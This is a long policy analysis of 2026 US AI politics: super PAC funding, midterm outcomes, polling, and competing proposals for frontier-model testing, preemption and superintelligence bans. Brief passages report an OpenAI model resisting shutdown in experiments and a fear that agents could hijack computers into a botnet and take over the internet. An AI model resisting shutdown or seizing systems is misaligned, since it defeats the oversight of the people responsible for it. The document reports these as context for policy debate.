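Leading the Future received $125 million from Greg Brockman of OpenAI, his wife, Andreessen Horowitz and that firm's two founders, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). By late October it had passed $20 million to its Republican arm, American Mission, and the same amount to its Democratic arm, Think Big. Defending Our Values had received about $8.2 million from Public First Action and its bipartisan super PAC. Republicans who favored light regulation could thus draw on more than twice as much money as those who favored safeguards. The gap was wider in Texas, where American Mission accounted for over three-quarters of AI-related PAC spending in congressional races through mid-March, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported.

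Leading the Future is not fully transparent either. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), it moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

Both networks spent most of their money before the general election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from campaign finance records that they put $50.7 million into the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million went into the primary of Bores, who had helped write New York's RAISE Act. He lost to another Democrat who also campaigned on AI safety. By late October, contested general election races had received only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending.

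Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Critics of the industry told Sledge that the super PACs had realized how unpopular AI had become. That is plausible, but a network that expects to fight over AI laws in 2027 and 2028 also has good reason to save money.

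### Taking AI money to campaign against AI companies

Stewart attacked the people who run AI companies for spending millions to influence Washington, but Public First Action took $40 million from one of those companies, Anthropic. The contradiction is awkward, especially with populists. A poll for the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, found that 54 percent of Trump voters thought Big Tech executives who seemed to support Trump were putting on an act. These voters are unlikely to assume that Anthropic's motives are pure.

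Their suspicion could be about regulatory capture. Testing and reporting cost a large developer a small share of its revenue and may cost a new rival a much larger share, so an established company can profit from rules it must also obey. Their suspicion could also be partisan, since Anthropic was in court against Trump's Defense Department and its employees give mostly to Democrats. The early leaders of Humans First, a group whose own funding is disputed, had asked politicians to refuse money from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

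Carson said that Public First Action also had donors who work at OpenAI, Google and X, according to an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website. This is a good answer to the charge that the group serves Anthropic alone, since those donors are unlikely to pay to give a competitor an advantage, but it does little to reassure voters who distrust the whole industry. Carson has also conceded that his side has far less money than Leading the Future, but argued that it needs less because the public already agrees with it.

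When it announced the first gift, Anthropic explained that companies building AI have a responsibility to make sure the technology serves the public good, "not just their own interests". The company also supports giving governments a way to block dangerous models, which could include its own. That is some evidence of sincerity, though it does not rule out a commercial motive.

The restriction on Anthropic's gifts is the most specific reply to the critics, but Public First Action weakened it by staying silent for two months. Transformer argued that the group had benefited from the mistaken belief that Anthropic would pay for campaigns, because politicians then saw the group as a match for Leading the Future. Public First Action could answer its critics better with a full list of the donors who did pay for its election ads than with any of these arguments.

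### How the candidates did

The super PACs' record is easier to judge than the $15 million program's, because each PAC supported or opposed particular candidates. Defending Our Values' network had mixed results. It spent $960,000 to help Marques win his primary in an Alabama district redrawn to favor Republicans, but he lost in November. It spent $263,000 to help Ricketts in his primary, and he kept his Senate seat. According to White, the network also spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans of Colorado, a Republican incumbent who lost. Conservatives who suspect the group of favoring Democrats can point to that race.

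Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive general election race. Estimates range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". In North Carolina, the network had helped Laurie Buckhout win a House primary. Buckhout also lost, after a super PAC backed by technology workers spent $612,000 against her.

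Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but Marques's defeat and the results for other Republican groups should have made it more careful. By mid-November, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans had put only 3 percent of its $345 million behind winners, and its House counterpart 4 percent of $222 million, according to PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026). Neither group focuses on AI. Republicans backed by AI money lost when almost all Republican money in competitive races was going to losing candidates.

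Overall win rates can mislead in the other direction, because a super PAC can improve its average by giving small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. The main example in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) is the cryptocurrency network Fairshake, whose candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future's wins in safe seats should count for little for the same reason.

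Republican primaries are a better guide to Republican opinion, because Democrats and independents decide many general elections. Republican primary voters showed no obvious preference between the two networks. They nominated Marques and Ricketts, whom one network supported, and Graham and Buckhout, whom the other supported.

Koltai studied more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that the ads often did not mention AI. Many voters therefore could not have known there were two sides on AI, and those persuaded by such an ad were not expressing an opinion about it. Leading the Future's money paid for an ad calling a Texas Republican, Chris Gober, a "MAGA warrior" and for another praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA". Public First Action's super PACs likewise praised or criticized Trump depending on the audience.

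### What Republicans tell pollsters

The Institute for Family Studies, which opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, published a poll on it before the Senate voted. It found that Americans opposed the moratorium by three to one, and Trump voters opposed it by more than 20 percentage points. The ratio does not show how many people had an opinion, since 60 percent against 20 and 30 percent against 10 are both three to one. People could also oppose the moratorium without wanting federal rules, as Senator Ron Johnson did.

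A July 2026 survey addressed federal safeguards more directly. It found strong bipartisan support for a federal agency to regulate AI and for a government-designed test to hold developers accountable, according to *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Hawley could cite this result in support of his testing bill. But people who support a government test may disagree about whether it should be mandatory for companies and what should happen to a model that fails. Hawley, Humans First and the White House differ on these points.

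Quinnipiac University, which runs its own polls and does not campaign on AI, found even broader agreement. Ninety-one percent of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, and 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies, Newsweek reported. (Kremer's 74 percent, also from Quinnipiac, came from a different question, about whether the government was doing enough.) Newsweek gave only national totals, but 91 percent is high enough to imply that most Republicans wanted guardrails. If Republicans are 30 percent of adults, at least about 70 percent of them did, even if the other 9 percent of Americans were all Republicans.

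However, "guardrails" is vague. Someone who thinks Trump's voluntary accord is enough could say yes, and so could someone who wants to ban superintelligence.

Other surveys suggest that Republicans are no longer more worried about AI than Democrats. In 2021 the Pew Research Center found that 45 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 31 percent of Democrats. By 2025 the figures were 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats. Pew also found in 2025 that 54 percent of Republicans, but only 36 percent of Democrats, trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Much of that gap probably reflects who was president. Republicans who trust the government to regulate AI well might welcome a new law, or they might be satisfied with Trump's decision not to ask for one.

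### Agreeing with a rule and voting for it

A Republican voter can tell a pollster that AI needs guardrails without giving anything up, but punishing a senator who blocks them means voting for a challenger in the primary, if there is a serious one, or for a Democrat in November. Suppose 80 of every 100 Republican voters favor a testing law but only two would change their vote over it. A senator who opposes the law risks only those two votes and may gain a large donor. Two votes in a hundred can still decide a close race, so a small group that cares intensely about AI may influence Congress more than a large majority that mildly agrees.

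The ballot measures came closest to a direct vote on AI. Stan reported that voters sided against data centers in 40 of the 41 measures. Many Republicans must have voted this way, unless nearly all the measures were in Democratic areas. The results show that opposition to the industry can appear in votes as well as polls. But people may vote against a data center because of electricity bills, water or noise and have no view on whether the government should test frontier models.

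Observers disagree about how much AI affected the candidates' races. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that opposition to data centers helped shape several important ones. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thought AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. The two accounts can both be right, since an issue can dominate a campaign's advertising and still change few votes. The size of the Democratic victory favors Hashim's view, because a swing that large needs a broader cause than AI. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) noted that Democrats won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932.

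Two days after the 2026 midterms, Sean Spicer, Trump's first White House press secretary, urged Republicans to write Trump's accord with the AI companies into law, which would make its voluntary promises legally binding. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026), he argued that this could help the party win the issue by 2028. He may be right, but the midterms did not test it. A 2028 primary between two otherwise similar Republicans who openly disagreed about AI rules would be a much better test.

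## How conservative positions differ from those of AI companies and progressives

Conservatives who want binding AI rules share some demands with Anthropic and Bernie Sanders. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, including its own, and Sanders would ban superintelligence. But Anthropic and Sanders have different reasons from Hawley or Bannon, and the laws they want differ even more.

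### AI executives ask for a slowdown

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if necessary, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). On September 12, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and over nine hours that day the four biggest AI labs all endorsed the idea, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

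Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up so much since the summer that safety work might fall behind. The second was the well-documented attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

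Amodei thinks the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks. Studying them would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so a delay would give them time to do that, but the public would have to trust companies to use the time for safety.

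On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law based on five principles. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them in detail:

1. Companies assess the risks of a frontier model whenever they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, test frontier models for biological, cybersecurity, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government can block a release, and can also stop training or internal use.
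3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company waits before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
5. The law moderates how fast AI advances across the industry.

The waiting period Amodei suggests for everyone would last 60 to 90 days, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model from November to January. Amodei still rejects a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

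Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made their own proposal the same day. They want companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people, and to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. A lower score means better prediction, but perplexity does not directly measure whether a model can hack a power station.

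Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei's outline is much closer to a bill.

### Companies and investors who want lighter rules

Other parts of the industry have campaigned mainly against state regulation. Leading the Future, the super PAC that Brockman helps fund, wants one federal standard in place of many state laws. Its nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, runs ads promoting the same agenda and does not have to disclose its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

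Brockman has called for limits on superintelligence while paying for a campaign against state AI rules. These positions are compatible, since he could want strict federal rules and no state rules. But Congress has passed no such federal rules, so for now a ban on state regulation would leave frontier developers with fewer legal duties than they have today.

In June, OpenAI proposed that Congress copy the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then preempt the states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls this approach "reverse federalism." OpenAI also wanted to strengthen CAISI and have it measure recursive self-improvement. Companies would have one set of rules, and the public would keep protections that some states already provide. But states could not add to those protections if they proved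 too weak.

Anthropic would let the states keep more power. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) opposes preemption unless Congress enacts rules at least as strong as the toughest ones the company proposes. Even then, federal law would displace state rules only on specific subjects, such as testing for catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says states should still regulate child safety and consumer protection. The company's position is close to the Alliance for a Better Future's slogan, "no preemption without protection", although the Alliance cares most about the subjects Anthropic would leave to the states.

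Some trade groups are hard to place on either side. After the midterms, the technology coalition Chamber of Progress called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards and hoped Democrats would pay more attention to consumer protection and to sharing AI's benefits, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026).

### The charge of regulatory capture

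David Sacks called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture". In a post quoted by VandeHei and Allen, he wrote that testing and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

Under Anthropic's June framework, a developer would have duties only if it trained models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. A hospital that adapts an existing model to its own records would almost certainly be exempt, as would most startups. Sacks's objection would be much weaker if Congress used these thresholds.

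Startups dispute that revenue thresholds spare them compliance costs, Lawfare reported. A startup that builds its product on a large company's model might pay more for that model, and one that hopes to grow has to plan for the rules it will face later. Exempting small developers also creates a safety risk. Anyone can download and customize some smaller models, and AI safety advocates have long worried that such systems would have few safeguards.

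A limit on the pace of development could also protect large companies, because the leaders are likely to stay ahead if every company slows down together. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

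Karpf and Sacks both distrust Amodei, but Sacks wants to drop the rules, while Karpf thinks society should stop giving Amodei so much power and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Hawley wants federal officials to run the tests, which puts him closer to Karpf.

Some of Anthropic's proposals are hard to explain as self-protection. A waiting period would most hurt the company with the best model, which has the most to gain from using it to build the next one. Anthropic also says following federal rules should not shield a company from lawsuits, which should please conservatives who oppose "AI amnesty". Amodei may both sincerely fear the technology and run a company that would profit from the rules he wants, so his motives reveal little about whether those rules are good.

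Amodei's support may still be a political burden. His proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* in the conservative magazine National Review (Terry, 2026). Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that AI leaders were becoming a serious political liability. A Republican senator who wants mandatory testing may therefore do better to quote Hawley than Amodei.

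### What progressives want

The bill that Sanders and Casar announced on September 3 would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator set safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Casar complained that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

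The regulator would be a cabinet-level agency that monitors frontier systems, supervises the removal of dangerous abilities and oversees the destruction of any superintelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves them. Both penalties are far harsher than the fines in Hawley's testing bill.

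The ban may also cover more than its name suggests. It includes systems with dangerous abilities such as "subverting shutdown commands". AFPI's Joel Thayer has cited experiments in which an OpenAI model resisted shutdown, so the bill, read strictly, might forbid some systems that companies already sell.

The Center for American Progress proposed a much smaller first step in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI*. It wants the House and Senate to form a joint committee on automated AI research, the same danger that worries Amodei. A joint committee would suit a subject now divided among many committees in both chambers. Congress could create one without Trump's signature, though a Senate minority could filibuster it. Even if created, the committee might accomplish little. The joint committee that Congress set up in 2011 to reduce the deficit, with equal numbers from each party, failed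 to agree on a plan.

In an October letter before the midterms, the progressive group Guardrails Action warned candidates that those who did not commit to safety regulations would face "active, mobilized opposition" (Gold, 2026). Public First Action had taken a friendlier approach to Republicans, buying advertisements for those who had already supported safeguards.

Democrats also disagree among themselves. Representative Sam Liccardo of California opposed Sanders's proposed moratorium on data centers, which puts him closer to the White House than to Sanders on this subject. In *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, published by his office, he argues that slowing innovation would let China write the rules for the next century. He would train workers for new jobs and use the construction boom to win other policy changes.

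### The libertarian alternative

In November, Cato's Londono urged the new Congress to pass a light-touch law that addresses the main concerns about AI without sacrificing innovation. In the Washington Examiner, Londono had also warned the Trump administration against responding to each new model with tougher rules, arguing that more powerful models will always bring additional risks, so a government that responds this way will keep adding restrictions. Supporters of safeguards could accept that prediction and reply that rules should become stricter as the danger grows.

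Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute contrasts an American habit of trying things first with a European habit of regulating first. In testimony to a House committee, he warned that American states were importing the European approach. Trying first works well when a product's early failures are small and its maker can fix them, but less well for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, since fixing the model would not stop the virus from spreading.

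Libertarians are also wary of the public mood. *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It* (Schlott, 2026) quotes the Cato commentator Rikki Schlott, who is suspicious when everyone suddenly becomes "very populist and passionate about an issue". Bannon and Sanders would see that passion as evidence that the public understands the stakes.

### The positions compared

None of the four groups has a single position on every issue, so the table names particular people and organizations where a group is divided.

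| | Conservatives who want rules | AI companies and investors | Progressives | Libertarians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State authority | Keep state laws unless Congress passes strong protections | Anthropic: narrow preemption; OpenAI: copy state safety laws, then preempt; Leading the Future: one federal standard | Keep state laws | Fewer rules at every level; divided on preemption |
| Approval before release | Humans First: yes; Hawley: testing only; AFPI: voluntary guidance | Anthropic: government power to block; OpenAI: proof of safeguards at each threshold; Sacks: opposed | Sanders: review by a new agency | Opposed |
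| Pause or ban | Bannon: no superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees; Heritage: no pause | Anthropic and OpenAI: slower progress or shared limits, no general pause | Sanders: pause advanced AI, ban superintelligence; Liccardo: do not slow down | Opposed |
| Children | Age checks, parental controls or a ban on AI companions | Leading the Future accepts some protections; Anthropic leaves the subject to states | Strong protections, sometimes through the same bills | Opposed to mandatory age checks |
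| Jobs | Preserve work; Hawley would reserve some jobs for humans | Amodei: wage insurance, tax credits and income support | More power for workers and a larger share of the gains | Let labor markets adjust |
| Bias | Stop discrimination against conservative views | Anthropic's safety framework does not cover it | Stop discrimination by race, sex and similar traits | Keep government out of what models say |
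| Data centers | Hawley: moratorium; AFPI: binding rules on energy costs | Build more | Sanders: moratorium; Liccardo: build | Let companies build |
| China and immigration | Deny China chips; Humans First: restrict visas | Anthropic: strict chip controls; Nvidia: allow sales; companies recruit abroad | Sanders: safety talks with China; critical of some work visas | Generally favor open trade and immigration |
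| International agreements | No global authority; some would accept a deal with China | Anthropic: coordinate with allies and, where possible, China; Google DeepMind: a global pact | Sanders: agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere | Wary of foreign regulatory models |

### Shared demands and different reasons

Conservatives and progressives have both defended state AI laws, but they worry about different abuses of federal power. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) told Democratic members of Congress that preemption would remove protections for children, creators and consumers while "concentrating regulatory authority in Trump's hands". In an earlier letter, the office of Representative Doris Matsui of California objected to using federal funds to make states abandon their AI laws (Matsui, 2025). Republican governors objected to the 2025 moratorium mainly because it would take away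 their states' powers. If a Democrat becomes president in 2029, some progressives may become more willing to override the states, while conservatives would have another reason to resist.

Axios noted that Bannon and Sanders have found common cause on data centers. Sanders wants a moratorium partly to slow AI development until democratic government can catch up. Many local opponents are more concerned about electricity bills, water and noise. Some of them might drop their objections if technology companies paid the full cost of their power and built quieter data centers, but Sanders would still object.

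Anthropic and the populist right both want to keep advanced chips from China. Amodei supports export controls as a way to make domestic regulation less risky, because American companies can safely slow down only if their Chinese rivals cannot catch up. He would also block China's remote access to data centers. Bannon wants to cut China off from the industry altogether, whether or not American companies slow down. The Sanders–Casar bill also includes export controls, but their purpose is to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, so the same reasoning could apply to a friendly country.

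Some progressives and conservatives also agree, less expectedly, on work visas. In January 2025 Sanders criticized the H-1B program, which admits skilled foreign workers, for helping companies replace Americans with cheaper labor. Populists on the right make the same complaint, but some supporters of Humans First's visa restrictions may care more about keeping out spies. Requiring companies to pay visa holders more might satisfy Sanders, but it would not address that concern.

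The parties agree most on protecting children, as the unanimous committee vote for the GUARD Act suggested. Social conservatives often fear that AI companions will weaken marriage and parental authority, while progressives more often treat them as an unsafe consumer product. A ban on sexual chatbots for minors addresses both concerns. The two groups might disagree about a rule that gives parents access to everything a teenager tells a chatbot, because progressives are more likely to worry about gay teenagers with hostile parents.

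### Shared language and opposed policies

Progressives and conservatives can mean different things by AI "discrimination." Progressives want to stop AI from treating job applicants or borrowers unfairly because of race or sex, and many also object to unequal effects that nobody intended. Blackburn's proposed auditors would look for discrimination based on viewpoint or political affiliation. A senator from either party could therefore support "audits for AI bias" but vote against the other party's version.

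Suppose an employer's hiring software recommends 30 percent of white applicants and 20 percent of Black applicants. A progressive auditor would ask whether the software's criteria are needed for the job. Many conservatives would see an order to narrow the gap as discrimination itself. Blackburn's auditor might instead ask whether the software penalizes applicants who mention volunteering for a Republican campaign. One law could forbid both racial and political discrimination, but conservatives and progressives would still disagree about whether unequal results alone should count as evidence of discrimination.

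People also use "human control" to mean different things. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman present control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. They write that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Sanders uses the danger of losing control to argue for an immediate pause. OpenAI could meet its own standard and still fail Bannon's, because in his view even a system that obeys its makers perfectly could leave Americans without control, with a few executives giving the orders.

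Almost everyone promises to protect workers. Amodei has suggested wage insurance, tax credits for keeping workers and long-term income support, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). Wage insurance makes up part of the loss when someone has to take a lower-paid job. If it covered half the loss, a worker whose pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 would receive $10,000 a year. Conservatives who value work might accept this because a person must have a job to collect. They might also like tax credits for employers who keep staff.

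Conservatives find it harder to accept income support for people who do not work, as Heritage's June paper made clear. Sanders has proposed a 32-hour week without a pay cut and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. His approach would keep people working, which many conservatives want, but most Republicans oppose his methods. Supporters of "sharing the benefits of AI" might therefore disagree about whether it means a smaller or larger welfare state.

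Conservatives who fear world government can support some international cooperation on AI without accepting a global pact. Trump rejected "globalist" control of AI, but his administration took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in his November essay. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has gone further by endorsing the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control. Such a pact would presumably require both the United States and China to limit what their companies build, whereas a hotline lets each government keep its own rules.

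### A federal testing agency

Hawley, Humans First, Anthropic and Sanders could all support a federal agency that tests frontier models, but they would start to disagree once Congress decided which companies to test.

Hawley's bill sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations regardless of revenue, while Anthropic's framework takes a company's revenue and research spending into account. Suppose one company earns $2 billion a year from AI and trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, while a smaller rival earns $20 million, spends $600 million a year on research, and trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Hawley's bill would cover only the rival. Anthropic's framework would cover only the larger company, because the rival earns and spends too little to qualify. Anthropic's rule would protect a young company from the fixed costs that Sacks complains about, but it would leave the more heavily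 trained model untested.

Suppose federal law covered an AI developer, and tests found that its model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Hawley's bill would let the developer decide what to do, while Humans First would want officials to refuse to approve the model. Sanders would have stopped advanced AI development until a federal agency had rules, and would want that agency to supervise the removal of the dangerous ability.

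Anthropic's June framework offers several ways to block a model. An agency could act if the company's own assessment or an independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to go to court first and forbid it to rely on its own opinion of the risk. Amodei's November outline would give the government clearer authority to block a model, but he still wants a well-defined process, which Anthropic has its own reasons to want after its dispute with the Defense Department.

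Each group would add conditions. Social conservatives would probably ask the agency to test chatbots for harm to children, a risk outside Anthropic's four categories. OpenAI would want CAISI to do the testing and federal rules to preempt state ones. Progressives would resist that preemption. Most libertarians would oppose compulsory testing, but they might tolerate a voluntary program with no power over releases.

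Companies could capture such an agency without bribing anyone. Most people who know how to test frontier models work for AI companies or depend on them for access, and an official who hopes to join a company later may hesitate to offend it. Anthropic suggests that the government rate outside evaluators and randomly assign the best of them, so that companies can't pick lenient ones. It also suggests pooled funding to keep the evaluators independent. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the country needs "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies", according to Stanton. Conservatives and progressives who distrust the industry could both support public funding for that expertise.

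Republicans and Democrats worry about political capture for different reasons. Republicans may fear that a Democratic administration would hold back a model because of its answers about elections or gender, while Democrats may fear that Trump's appointees would reward companies whose executives donate to his allies. Trump would also nominate the head of the agency Sanders has proposed if Congress created it before 2029. A Democratic Senate could reject his nominees, but it could not make him choose someone who wanted to enforce the law.

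Anthropic proposes that the agency hold equally capable models to the same standards and ignore anything unrelated to the listed risks. It also proposes letting companies appeal quickly to a court. Those limits would help a conservative company under a Democratic president as much as a liberal one under Trump. They would also prevent the agency from acting on a new danger until Congress or a formal rule added it to the list. Sanders might consider such an agency too weak, while Sacks could still object to what it would cost.
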